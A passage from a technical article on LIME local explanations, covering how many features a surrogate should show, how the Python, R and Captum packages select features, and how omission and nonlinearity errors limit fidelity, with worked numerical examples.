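# How many features should a local linear explanation show? Sparsity and fidelity in LIME-style surrogates

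## What does it mean to limit the features in a local explanation?

Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around one input, and the linear model's weights serve as the explanation. LIME is "model-agnostic" because it uses only the complex model's inputs and outputs, not its internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?*. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers citing it by January 2025.

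LIME's explanations are usually short. For a two-hundred-word product review, LIME may highlight six words, each with a positive or negative weight, although the model could have used all two hundred. Someone chose that limit of six, or it came from a default setting.

### A spam filter and seven words

In Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME*, a deep decision tree trained on YouTube comments gives the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 0.99 probability of being spam. A local explanation tries to identify which words led to that prediction.

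LIME first describes the comment in units a person can read, here seven on-off switches, one for each word (the smiley counts as a word). This is the interpretable representation. The model itself may work with something quite different, such as long vectors of numbers. For images the switches stand for patches of similar pixels, and for tables they usually stand for ranges of values. LIME then deletes words at random, feeds each altered comment (a perturbation sample) to the model and records the output. Molnar lists five of them:

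| Altered comment | Spam probability | Proximity weight |
|---|---|---|
| For Song visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| For visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Christmas Song visit my ;) | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| For Song visit ;) | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Christmas Song visit ;) | 0.17 | 0.57 |

The last column is the share of words kept, which gives more weight to comments closer to the original. We then fit a linear model to the weighted samples. For these five rows, a very short model is enough. It starts at 0.17 and adds 0.82 if "channel!" is present. This linear model is the surrogate, and its one non-zero weight is the explanation.

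The actual software does the same on a larger scale. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the default text version, which makes 5,000 altered documents. For each one, it picks at random how many words to delete, from one to all of them, and then which ones. Deleting a word removes every occurrence of it. Each sample is weighted by a proximity kernel, which falls off exponentially with the squared distance from the original. For text, the weight depends only on how many words are deleted. With the default settings and a seven-word comment, a sample missing one word gets a weight of about 0.96, one missing three gets 0.62, and one missing six gets 0.05.

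### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g ∈ G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the input and f is the complex model, which for a classifier outputs the probability of one class. G is the family of candidate surrogates, in this case all linear models over the on-off switches, and g is one member of it. πₓ is the proximity kernel centred on x. L measures how badly g matches f near x, Ω measures how complicated g is, and the explanation ξ(x) is the g with the lowest total. For the mismatch they use a weighted squared loss:

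L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the perturbation samples. Each appears twice, as z, the altered text that the model receives, and as z′, the same text written as a string of ones and zeros for the surrogate. The limit on length sits in the other term:

Ω(g) = ∞ · 1[‖w_g‖₀ > K]

The symbol w_g stands for the surrogate's list of weights, and ‖w_g‖₀ counts how many of them are not zero. The bracket equals 1 if this count exceeds K, the feature budget, and 0 otherwise. A surrogate with K words or fewer therefore has no complexity penalty, while one with more than K words has an infinite penalty. K only sets a maximum, so with K = 6, a one-word explanation and a six-word explanation both have zero penalty, and only the quality of the fit decides between them.

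Finding the exact best set of words for an explanation would mean comparing every set the limit allows. A document with fifty distinct words has about 15.9 million possible sets of six. Ribeiro and colleagues use an approximation, K-Lasso, which first picks words up to the limit K and then refits their weights.

### Measuring the match

Local fidelity is how closely the surrogate matches the complex model near the input. Ribeiro and colleagues require only local fidelity because a fully faithful description of a complex model would often have to be the model itself. They also point out that a feature can matter a lot across a dataset but hardly at all for one input, or the other way round.

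The loss L is an awkward yardstick, since it grows with the number of samples and with how much the model's output happens to vary. Weighted R² removes both problems:

R² = 1 − [ Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² ] / [ Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − f̄)² ]

where f̄ is the proximity-weighted average of the model's outputs. It gives the share of the weighted variation in those outputs that the surrogate reproduces. A value of 1 means a perfect match on the samples. A value of 0 means that the surrogate does no better than repeating the average. In the five rows above, the surrogate built on "channel!" reaches 1. The best surrogate built on "my" alone reaches only 0.42, so two explanations of the same length can differ a lot in fidelity.

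The LIME Python package returns an R² score with every explanation, and practitioners use it as a fidelity measure. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, averages the score over all test cases. But a high score is weaker evidence of fidelity than it looks. According to the documentation of ELI5, another explanation package, the altered inputs may be too easy and uniform, or the kernel so narrow that the neighbourhood contains nothing of interest.

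R² also measures fit across a neighbourhood, so it can be high even when the surrogate doesn't match the model at the input being explained. In experiments for *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found that LIME kept to its feature limit but systematically failed to reproduce the model's output for that input. Their own method requires the surrogate to match the model there. LIME users can check for a mismatch because the package also returns the surrogate's prediction for the original input.

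### Limit, penalty and display cut

Three practices produce a short list of weights, and researchers often conflate them. One is the hard limit K in the formula above, which excludes any surrogate with more than K non-zero weights.

A penalty discourages large weights, and the fit determines how many features remain. The best-known case is the Lasso, which minimises L + λ · Σ|wⱼ|, where L is the loss and Σ|wⱼ| is the total absolute size of the weights. As λ rises, the weights shrink and some reach exactly zero. The same λ may keep two words in the explanation of one comment and fifteen in another, and the number isn't known before fitting. Because the penalty also shrinks the weights that remain, they tend to understate the words' effects.

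The LIME paper's notation can be confusing because Ω appears where a penalty normally would. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, restate the objective and call Ω a "complexity penalty". That is formally correct for a term that jumps from zero to infinity, but a reader will probably picture a penalty that increases gradually. *The Query Channel* (2026), an information-theoretic analysis of explanation methods, attributes LIME's sparsity to a Lasso-type penalty. K-Lasso uses that penalty to choose the words but drops it before computing the final weights, and K still limits the number of words.

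The default text version of LIME contains another λ, which has almost no effect on the explanation's length. Mardaoui and Garreau explain that the final fit is a ridge regression, which penalizes the squares of the weights. Ridge shrinks weights but does not generally set them to zero. At the default λ = 1, with 5,000 samples and a few dozen distinct words, the penalty's effect is so small that they leave it out of their analysis.

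With a display cut, the software fits a weight for every feature, then shows only the largest few. LIME's image explainer does this by default. It allows up to 100,000 patches in the fit, in effect all of them, and a separate function then displays five, leaving out any that count against the label. Some tools limit features both during the fit and at display. SelfExplainML's *LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation)*, a software guide, uses a Lasso surrogate to explain a prediction of bicycle rentals, then plots the top ten features.

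Limiting an explanation's features from the start can give different contributions than hiding some features when the explanation is displayed. Koriche and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant to whom a model assigns an interest rate of 8%. In their two-feature explanation, a low debt ratio contributes −3 percentage points and a short credit history contributes +11. If the display showed only the credit history, readers would see a contribution of +11 points for a rate of 8%. If the explanation were limited to one feature from the start, that feature would contribute 8 points, because their rule requires contributions to add up to the prediction. LIME has no such rule, but K-Lasso refits the weights of the words it keeps, and those weights can absorb part of the effect of the words left out.

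Koriche and colleagues raise the same objection to trimming Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of dividing a prediction among all the features. The shares plus a baseline add up to the prediction, but they no longer do if someone keeps only the k largest. R² has a similar problem when the software fits forty weights but displays five, because the reported score describes the forty-weight model, which the reader never sees. In their reporting checklist, Sarpong and Commey therefore ask researchers to state what counts as a feature and whether they thresholded the attributions before showing them.

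### Why have a limit, and which one?

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, nobody can be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can inspect every weight. A linear model is therefore not necessarily readable. They add that readability depends on the audience, since machine-learning practitioners may be able to understand a small Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilistic dependencies), while lay readers may be more comfortable with a few weighted features.

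A short list also lets a reader estimate how the prediction would change if some features were removed. Ribeiro's blog post *LIME* (2016) shows a six-word explanation for a forest of 500 decision trees that sorts newsgroup messages into "atheism" and "Christianity". The forest is right on 92.4% of test messages. It gives the message being explained a 0.57 probability of "atheism", and the explanation gives "Host" and "NNTP" weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both words should therefore lower the probability to about 0.31. A reader can quickly work this out and notice that both words come from an email header and shouldn't affect how the message is classified.

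None of this determines a specific value for K. The 2016 paper says that K could be "as big as the user can handle", or could differ from one input to the next, but it uses a constant and leaves other values to future work. K was 10 both in the simulated-user tests, where a program stood in for the reader, and in the paper's illustration with an image classifier.

In their first experiment with people, Ribeiro and colleagues set K to 6, so each explanation showed six words. They gave online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk explanations for six documents and asked which of two text classifiers would do better in the real world. One classifier had higher test accuracy (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower accuracy on a fresh set of web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Most workers picked the classifier that did better on the fresh pages. In the next experiment, workers saw ten documents with ten words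 each and marked words that the worse classifier should stop using. Over three rounds, their deletions improved its accuracy on the fresh pages.

These results are good evidence that short explanations can be useful, but they provide very little evidence about how short explanations should be, because no experiment compared different values of K. The two experiments, which used K = 6 and K = 10, also differed in task and number of documents, so comparing them would not help either.

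The objective can't determine the number of features, K, either. A surrogate with five words is also allowed when the limit is six, because the sixth weight can be zero, so the lowest achievable loss on a given set of samples can only fall or stay level as K grows. Matching the model as closely as possible would therefore justify including every feature, whereas ease of reading alone would favour just one. Molnar observes that in practice LIME optimises only the loss, and the user has to decide on the complexity.

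Allowing more features also does not guarantee that the surrogate matches the model. Knab and colleagues attribute poor fidelity to unhelpful perturbation samples and badly chosen features, as well as to overly simple surrogates. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". An explanation made of image patches cannot express that the model relies on the colour of the whole picture, however many patches it includes. When the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, a linear surrogate may still describe it badly after using every available feature.

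## How does the software choose which features to keep?

Once someone has set the feature budget K, the software has to choose which K features to keep. It already has the perturbation samples, the model's outputs and the proximity weights. The samples form a table with one row per sample and one column per feature, usually filled with ones and zeros. The software has to find the K columns that together best reproduce the model's outputs.

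Ribeiro and colleagues published one method for choosing features, K-Lasso, but their Python package uses two others by default, forward selection and highest-weights selection. All three work from the same table, but they can return different explanations.

### Why not try every set?

The number of feature sets to try grows very quickly, from 142,506 with 30 features and K = 5 to about 82 billion with 200 features and K = 6.

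This search is hard to shorten safely, because the best pair of features need not include the best single feature. Standard optimisation methods don't help much either, because they usually improve a solution by changing its weights gradually, while the number of non-zero weights jumps in whole steps. Flaschel, Hastie and Kuhl (2025), in *Non-smooth optimization meets automated material model discovery*, meet the same problem when they search for short formulas that describe how materials deform. They say the search takes so much computation because of these jumps and because the problem is non-convex, which means that a search can get stuck at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall.

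Ribeiro and colleagues call the exact problem intractable, which is fair for a long document but too strong for a small table. With 30 features and K = 5, a laptop can check all 142,506 sets in seconds, because every fit reuses the same few sums and none needs a new query to the complex model. Still, neither the Python package nor its R counterpart offers an exhaustive search.

### K-Lasso

K-Lasso avoids the search by replacing the count of non-zero weights with the Lasso penalty, which also sets some weights to zero but changes smoothly enough to make the problem easy to solve. Since it is hard to predict how many features a single penalty value will keep, K-Lasso computes the Lasso path, which is the set of solutions for all penalty values, and looks for a solution with at most K features.

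An algorithm called least angle regression computes the path. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, and Flaschel and colleagues both set it out step by step:

1. All weights start at zero, so the surrogate predicts the average output for every sample. The part of the output that the surrogate doesn't reproduce is the residual.
2. The algorithm finds the feature that is most strongly correlated with the residual, positively or negatively, and moves its weight away from zero. As the weight grows, this correlation weakens.
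3. When a second feature becomes equally correlated with the residual, it enters. Both weights now move together, in proportions that keep the two correlations equal, until a third feature catches up.
4. If a weight returns to zero along the way, that feature leaves, and the algorithm works out a new direction for the others. The feature may enter again later.
5. The path ends at the ordinary least-squares fit with every feature included.

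Adding step 4 to plain least angle regression makes the result match the Lasso exactly. All feature weights change linearly between the points where a feature enters or leaves, so the algorithm only has to record those points. To account for the proximity kernel, the software multiplies each row of the table by the square root of its proximity weight before it starts.

In the package's source code, mirrored on uithub, LIME starts at the end of the path, where all features are included, and moves back until it reaches a point with at most K non-zero weights. Features can leave as the path progresses, so the number of non-zero weights may rise, fall and rise again. Moving back finds the last point within the limit, which has the weakest penalty and closest fit of the points that meet it.

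K-Lasso then keeps the selected features but discards their shrunken weights. A second regression gives these features their final weights, using ordinary least squares in the 2016 paper and ridge regression in the software.

### Forward selection and highest weights

Forward selection builds the explanation one feature at a time. It first fits a one-feature surrogate for each candidate and keeps the feature with the highest weighted R². It then tries each remaining feature alongside those already kept, adds the best, and repeats until it has K features. To choose five features out of 30, it needs 30 + 29 + 28 + 27 + 26 = 140 regressions, compared with 142,506 for the exhaustive search.

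Forward selection never removes a feature. If the first choice becomes redundant once others are added, it stays in the explanation and counts toward the feature limit. The method can also pass over a useful feature that is strongly correlated with one already chosen. Flaschel and colleagues cite a 2004 paper in which Efron and colleagues call such methods "overly greedy" for this reason. Least angle regression moves in smaller steps, adjusting a feature's weight only until another feature is equally correlated with the remaining error.

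Highest-weights selection instead fits one surrogate with all the features, ranks them by the size of their weights and keeps the top K. A second regression then sets the final weights for those K features, so the procedure takes two fits, however large K is. The first fit uses a very small ridge penalty (0.01), which has little effect unless some columns are nearly identical or there are too few samples.

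According to LIME's documentation, the Python package ranks features by their absolute weight multiplied by their value in the original input. For words and image patches, this gives the same ranking as weight alone, because every feature is present in the original and has the value 1. The ranking can differ for tables if the user chooses not to divide numerical columns into ranges. A feature with a value of zero then goes to the bottom, whatever its weight.

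### What the packages do by default

The Python package defaults to "auto" feature selection, which uses forward selection when K is 6 or less and highest-weights selection when K is above 6. To use K-Lasso's selection step, the user has to select "lasso_path". The R package has the same rule, according to its manual, *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty, 2025). It also has an option that picks features with a decision tree.

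| Package | Default K | Default way of choosing features | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME for Python, tables | 10 | Highest weights | Ridge regression |
| LIME for R | None, so the user must set it | Forward selection up to K = 6, highest weights above | Ridge regression |
| Captum | No K | Lasso with a fixed penalty | Lasso, with no second fit |

The default is therefore not the published method, and the literature doesn't always reflect this. Zhou and colleagues write that the Lasso is often LIME's default solver, and they study its instability in explanations with five features, but the "auto" setting would use forward selection when K = 5. Mardaoui and Garreau leave feature selection out of their analysis. Their results describe the fit with all words included, which is the first stage of highest-weights selection but is not part of forward selection.

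The documentation doesn't say why the rule changes at six, but it warns that forward selection is slow when K is high, so the reason is probably speed. Raising K from 6 to 7 adds a feature and also switches the selection method, so the seven-feature explanation may leave out some of the six features in the shorter one. If someone repeated the 2016 paper's two human-subject experiments with today's default settings, the software would use forward selection in the one with K = 6 and highest weights in the one with K = 10. To study the effect of length alone, a researcher has to manually set one method for all lengths.

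Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch models, by default uses a Lasso surrogate with a penalty of 1.0, fitted to 25 samples, according to its documentation page *LIME*. It has no K, so the number of features kept depends on how large the penalty is relative to the scale of the model's output.

A penalty of 1.0 is very large for a model that outputs probabilities. Captum does this fit with scikit-learn, whose Lasso sets all weights to zero unless the covariance between some feature and the output is larger than the penalty. An on-off feature and a probability each have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so their covariance can't exceed 0.25. The default explanation of a probability would therefore contain no features.

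If the model outputs an unbounded score instead, a feature has to change the score by more than about 4 points to appear, and the Lasso shrinks the reported effect by about 4 points. Users can supply their own surrogate, and one with a penalty of 0.01 would lower the threshold to about 0.04.

### When one feature stands in for two others

A small example shows how the three methods can disagree. Suppose that a model uses three numerical features and computes

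f = x₁ + x₂ + 0.1·x₃

In the weighted samples, each feature has a variance of 1. The features x₁ and x₂ are independent, but x₃ has a correlation of 0.6 with each. All three equal 1 in the input being explained, so highest-weights selection ranks them by weight alone. The budget is K = 2.

The best pair is x₁ and x₂, since x₃ has very little influence on the model. Together they reach an R² of 0.999. Highest-weights selection picks this pair because the fit with all three features recovers the weights 1, 1 and 0.1.

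Forward selection first picks the single feature that gives the best surrogate, which here is x₃. Because x₃ is correlated with both of the important features, it carries some information about each. On its own it reaches an R² of 0.751, while x₁ or x₂ alone reaches only 0.499. Forward selection then adds either x₁ or x₂ and ends with an R² of 0.806.

K-Lasso also starts with x₃. When the weight of x₃ reaches 0.6, all three features are equally correlated with the residual. Since x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable in this model, they enter together, so the path goes from one feature to three and never has exactly two. With a strict limit of two, K-Lasso therefore keeps only x₃, and the second fit raises its weight from 0.6 to 1.3.

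| Method | Features kept | Final weights | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | x₁, x₂ | 1.06, 1.06 | 0.999 |
| Highest weights | x₁, x₂ | 1.06, 1.06 | 0.999 |
| Forward selection | x₃, x₁ (or x₂) | 1.04, 0.44 | 0.806 |
| K-Lasso | x₃ | 1.30 | 0.751 |

The weights are as misleading as the selection. The forward-selection explanation gives x₃ a weight of 1.04, so a reader would conclude that it is the most important feature, but its weight in the model is 0.1. The surrogate's weight for x₃ includes most of the effect of the missing feature.

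The exact tie in K-Lasso comes from the tidy numbers. Flaschel and colleagues treat two features entering at once as a special case that is very unlikely in noisy data. With a finite number of samples, x₁ or x₂ would enter slightly earlier than the other, and K-Lasso would keep it together with x₃. This would give the same result as forward selection, with an R² of about 0.806.

K-Lasso can do better than forward selection when a feature leaves the path. Suppose we change the sign of the smallest weight, so that the model is x₁ + x₂ − 0.1·x₃. Both methods still select x₃ first. On the Lasso path, however, the weight of x₃ falls back to zero as the weights of x₁ and x₂ grow, leaving only those two features until x₃ returns with a negative weight. The software searches the path backward from the end, so it finds the stretch with two features and keeps the best pair, with an R² of 0.998. Forward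 selection can't drop x₃ and ends with an R² of 0.753.

### When a feature appears twice

Highest-weights selection has trouble with a different kind of table. Suppose that the model is

f = z + 0.6·w

where z and w are independent and each has a variance of 1. The table contains z twice, as two columns that are almost identical. This could happen with a length recorded in both centimetres and inches, with a little rounding in each. The budget is K = 1.

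The fit with all features splits the weight of z between its two copies, so each gets about 0.5. That leaves w with the largest weight, 0.6, so highest-weights selection keeps w and reaches an R² of only 0.26. Forward selection tests the features one at a time, so the second copy doesn't lower the first one's score. It keeps one copy of z and reaches 0.74. K-Lasso does the same once sampling noise has made one copy slightly more correlated with the output than the other.

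A budget of two features would solve the problem in this example. Highest-weights selection would keep w and one copy of z, the second fit would restore that copy's weight to about 1, and the R² would be almost 1. With more copies of z, the problem persists at larger budgets. Ten copies would have weights of about 0.1 each, so every other feature with a weight above 0.1 would rank ahead of them.

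Neither default method is better in general, because each can fail when features are correlated. Forward selection can wrongly pick a feature that resembles several important ones, and highest-weights selection can miss an important feature that has close copies.

### When do the three methods agree?

If the columns are uncorrelated, removing one of them doesn't change the weights of the others. Each feature then has a single weight b, whichever other features are in the surrogate, and this is true even if the complex model is not linear. The methods differ only in how they turn this weight into a ranking. If v is the variance of the feature's column, then:

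- highest-weights selection ranks features by |b|, for features with the value 1 in the original input;
- forward selection ranks them by |b|·√v, because the R² that a feature adds is proportional to b²·v;
- the Lasso path in LIME's code ranks them by |b|·v, because a feature enters when the penalty falls to the size of its covariance with the output.

If all the columns have the same variance, these three rankings are identical, so the methods choose the same features except for differences caused by sampling noise. This noise can swap the order of two features with similar weights between runs.

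The Lasso and forward selection can rank uncorrelated features differently if the features' variances differ. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, least angle regression first scales all columns to the same size, which would make the two rankings match in this case. LIME's code centres the columns and applies the proximity weights but doesn't rescale the columns, so its Lasso path favours features with high variance.

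Whether LIME's columns are uncorrelated and equally scaled depends on how it alters the input, which differs for tables, images and text.

For tabular data, the Python package samples each column separately. It uses a normal distribution based on the training data's mean and spread for numerical features, and the training data's frequencies for categorical ones. Age and income are therefore independent in the perturbation samples, even if they are strongly correlated in the real data.

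The default proximity kernel doesn't bring back correlation between features, although a kernel could, since it gives some combinations of values more weight than others. With on-off features, the default kernel multiplies a sample's weight by the same factor for every feature that differs from the original, which leaves independent columns independent. Consistent with this, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), a theoretical analysis of LIME for tables, shows that when the complex model is linear, each surrogate weight depends only on the model's coefficient for that feature and on how LIME has divided that feature into ranges. In R, the default weighting uses Gower distance, an average of the differences in each column, so the argument doesn't carry over exactly, but the correlation this weighting introduces should be small when there are many columns.

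With the default settings, LIME would draw x₁, x₂ and x₃ from a table independently, so the two examples above would cause no trouble. However, some samples would combine values that never occur together in reality. The developers' list of possible improvements on uithub includes "some form of conditional sampling", which would take the relationships between columns into account. ELI5's alternative implementation samples data other than text by kernel density estimation, which places new points near existing ones. If it does this for all columns jointly, it preserves much of their correlation. The choice of selection method would matter more with these more realistic samples.

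Unequal scale is a problem even with the default sampler. By default, LIME divides a numerical feature into quartiles, so about a quarter of the training data falls in the same range as the original input. The resulting on-off column has a variance of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. If only 2% of the training data shares the input's value for a categorical feature, that column's variance is about 0.02.

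Suppose the rare category has a weight of 0.30 and the quartile feature a weight of 0.12. Highest-weights selection ranks the rare category first. Forward selection and the Lasso path both rank the quartile feature first, because so few samples contain the rare category that it accounts for little of the variation in the output. The highest-weights ranking is more useful for finding what affected this prediction most, while the other is more useful for finding what best predicts the model's output across the neighbourhood.

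For images, LIME switches each patch on or off independently with probability one half, so the columns, one per patch, all have the same variance. The kernel depends on how many patches remain, which makes the columns slightly correlated, at about −0.001 with 50 patches. The selection methods would therefore agree on which patches to keep. By default, the image explainer fits all the patches and shortens the list only for display. Because the columns are almost uncorrelated, refitting with only the displayed patches would barely change their weights.

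For text, the sampling method itself makes the columns correlated, because the number of deleted words varies so much between samples. A sample that is missing a particular word has probably lost many others too. For a long document, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas imply a correlation of about one third between any two words. The default kernel, which favours samples with few deletions, reduces the correlation to about 0.2.

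All words still have the same variance, and every pair has the same correlation, so no word is a close copy of another and no single word can replace two others. But the correlation affects the ranking. In a sample with many words left, the words that raise the prediction tend to be present together. Each of them looks more important than it is, because its presence signals that the others are present. A word that lowers the prediction looks less important than it is, because it also tends to appear with the words that raise the prediction.

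Suppose seven words in a long document each raise the predicted probability by 0.10, one word lowers it by 0.20, and the rest have no effect. The correlation between any two words is 0.2, and K = 2. Highest-weights selection keeps the negative word and one of the positive ones, which gives an R² of 0.30. Forward selection keeps two positive words and reaches 0.39, the highest R² possible with two words. It doesn't add the negative word until the third or fourth step, although this word has twice the effect of any other.

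Forward selection gives the better fit in this case, but its explanation omits the word whose deletion would change the prediction most. Highest-weights selection includes that word, but the second fit changes its weight from −0.20 to −0.10 and the positive word's weight from 0.10 to 0.20. A reader would correctly learn that one of the two words counts against the prediction, but would wrongly conclude that the positive word has the stronger effect.

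## How much local accuracy is lost when features are dropped?

Even with the best choice of features, a short surrogate can differ from the complex model for two reasons. The model may not behave linearly around the input (nonlinearity error), and the surrogate leaves out features that have some effect (omission error). Raising the feature budget K reduces omission error but not nonlinearity error.

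### Separating the two errors

Let g_all be the surrogate fitted with every available feature, and g_K the surrogate refitted with only K of them. If both fits use weighted least squares on the same samples, the short surrogate's error splits into two sums:

Σ πₓ · (f − g_K)² = Σ πₓ · (f − g_all)² + Σ πₓ · (g_all − g_K)²

The sum with f − g_all on the right is the nonlinearity error, and the sum with g_all − g_K is the omission error. They add up exactly because the least squares residual, f − g_all, is uncorrelated with every feature column, and therefore with any weighted sum of the features, including g_all − g_K.

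Dividing by the total weighted variation in the model's output gives a simple rule:

R²_K = R²_all × s_K

Here s_K is the share of the full surrogate's variation that the short surrogate reproduces. If R²_all is 0.70, the short surrogate's R² cannot exceed 0.70, whatever the value of K. LIME's ridge penalty makes the rule only approximate, but the error is negligible at the default settings.

Nonlinearity error can be large even when the model is very simple and the surrogate has access to every word the model uses. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two particular words are both present and 0 otherwise, and each word is present in a random half of the samples. The best linear surrogate gives each word a weight of 0.5 and reaches an R² of only 0.67. If the model needs three words, the best possible R² falls to 0.43. If it outputs 1 when exactly one of two words is present, both weights are zero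 and so is the R².

*LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes a similar problem with a photograph that an image classifier labels "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. LIME divides the photograph into 11 patches and gives the two highest-weighted patches weights of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first visible, the probability is 77%. Adding the second raises it to just 81%, despite that patch's weight of 0.3. Both patches are already in the explanation, so a higher K wouldn't fix this.

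Part of the trouble in this example is that LIME hides a patch by filling it with its average colour, which can leave outlines that the classifier still recognises. When Sokol and Flach blacked out everything except the top patch, "Eskimo dog" was no longer among the classifier's two most likely labels.

Nonlinearity error tends to grow with the complexity of the model being explained. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that the R² of a linear surrogate fell sharply on five datasets as the neural network became more complex. An ordinary decision tree also did poorly once the network had more than two or three layers. A neural decision tree, which is a more flexible surrogate, kept a high R², but it is harder to read than a short list of weights.

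Changing the neighbourhood can also improve local accuracy. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, replaced LIME's on-off switches with small continuous changes to the input. Despite the name, this is a different method from that of Zhou and colleagues. With six features and the best kernel width for each method, the average R² for a deep network that classifies time series was 0.10 with LIME and 0.73 with s-LIME. For a logistic regression on another time-series dataset, the scores were 0.58 with LIME and 0.99 with s-LIME.

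The two methods are scored on different neighbourhoods, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. But a score of 0.99 with six features means that limiting the explanation to six lost almost no accuracy close to the input. Just narrowing LIME's kernel doesn't have the same effect. In one explanation of a wine classifier, a very narrow kernel put nearly all the weight on the original input, and every coefficient became zero.

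### What each feature adds to the fit

How much omission error a limit causes depends on how the weights are distributed. The calculation is simplest if the feature columns are uncorrelated and all have the same variance v. The variance of the full surrogate is then

v · (b₁² + b₂² + … + b_d²)

where the b's are the feature weights and d is the number of features. Dropping a column doesn't change the other weights, so the short surrogate's variance is the same sum over only the features it keeps. Dividing one by the other cancels v:

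s_K = (sum of the K kept squared weights) / (sum of all squared weights)

Each feature's share of the fit is therefore proportional to its squared weight. If the columns have different variances, the share is proportional to the squared weight times the column's variance.

LIME's image sampler very nearly meets both conditions. The sampler Koriche and colleagues use for their own method meets them exactly, because it flips each feature independently with the same probability.

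In this example, five features have weights of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. Their squares are 0.09, 0.04, 0.01, 0.0025 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.145. The table is for a full surrogate with an R² of 0.70, where each feature is present in half of the samples and the samples are not weighted by proximity. The typical error is the root mean square difference between the surrogate and the model, in percentage points of probability.

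| K | Share of the linear fit | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.43 | 17.1 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.63 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 97% | 0.68 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.69 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.70 | 12.5 |

Adding a second feature clearly lowers the typical error, but going from two features to five lowers it by only another 1.4 points, because most of the remaining error is due to nonlinearity.

Now suppose a model relies on 20 features with equal weights. Each contributes 5% of the fit, so K = 5 keeps only 25% whichever features are chosen, and keeping 90% takes 18 features. With the same R²_all of 0.70, a five-feature explanation would have an R² of about 0.18.

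The same K can therefore reduce local accuracy very little for one prediction and a lot for another. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) measured how evenly explanations spread importance across features, along with their faithfulness and robustness, on 32 datasets. They concluded that the quality of explanations seemed to depend most on the dataset's complexity and feature distribution, and less on whether the model's predictions were correct.

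Squaring can also understate how much small features matter to a reader. In the five-feature example, the three smallest weights add up to 0.20, as much as the second-largest weight, but they account for only 10% of the fit. All three features are absent together in only one sample out of eight, so their combined effect has little influence on R². A reader who used the two-feature explanation to predict the effect of removing all three would be off by 20 points.

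Dropping features also causes an error at the original input, where all five features are present. Each feature is present in only half of the samples, so the three dropped features, which have a total effect of 0.20 at the original input, have an average effect of 0.10. When the software refits the surrogate with the other two features, it adds only this average to the constant term. The two-feature surrogate's prediction at the original input is therefore 0.10 lower than the full surrogate's.

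This can cause the mismatch that Koriche and colleagues found in LIME. Their own method must match the original prediction exactly, but LIME sometimes fitted the surrounding samples better. They attribute this to LIME not having to match that prediction.

### What happens to the remaining weights

If the columns are correlated, dropping a feature also changes the weights of the features that stay. Suppose that two features have equal variance and a correlation of r. If we drop feature 2 and refit, the weight of feature 1 becomes

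b₁′ = b₁ + r · b₂

The refit improves the predictions, but the new weight combines the effects of both features.

Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, give an example in which a linear model predicts a child's age from height and weight. The two measurements have a correlation of 0.9, and the fitted model, in standardised units, is

age = 2.12 · height − 0.94 · weight

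The mean squared error is 0.25, compared with 2.04 for a model with no features. If we drop weight and refit, the coefficient for height falls from 2.12 to about 1.27. If we drop height instead, the coefficient for weight changes from −0.94 to about +0.97.

Both signs are correct, but they describe different relationships. Heavier children are usually older, because they are usually taller. Among children of the same height, however, the model predicts a lower age for the heavier ones. A one-feature explanation does not show this second relationship.

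R² is a poor guide to this kind of distortion. Dropping weight lowers it only from 0.88 to 0.79, although the coefficient for height falls by 40%. Skipping the refit would keep height's coefficient at 2.12, but the mean squared error would be 1.13, compared with 0.42 after refitting.

The effect is systematic in LIME's text explanations, because of the correlation of about 0.2 between any two words in a long document. If every pair of columns has the same correlation r and the same variance, refitting adds the following amount to the weight of each remaining word:

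[ r / (1 + (K − 1) · r) ] × (sum of the dropped weights)

With r = 0.2 and K = 6, the bracket equals 0.1. Suppose the explanation leaves out 30 words that each raise the probability by 0.01. Together they contribute 0.30, so the weight of each of the six displayed words rises by 0.03. A word with a weight of 0.05 in the full surrogate would be shown with 0.08, and one with −0.05 would be shown with −0.02. The reader would overestimate the evidence for the prediction and underestimate the evidence against it, even if the six words were the right ones to show.

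### Measured losses

Bertsimas and colleagues also provide a formal way to describe the cost of a limit. They treat a model as something a person builds or reads in small steps. For a linear model, a step changes one coefficient, so the smallest number of steps needed to build it from nothing is the number of non-zero coefficients. They then look for the most accurate model at each level of complexity:

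minimise c(m) subject to 𝓛(m) ≤ ℓ

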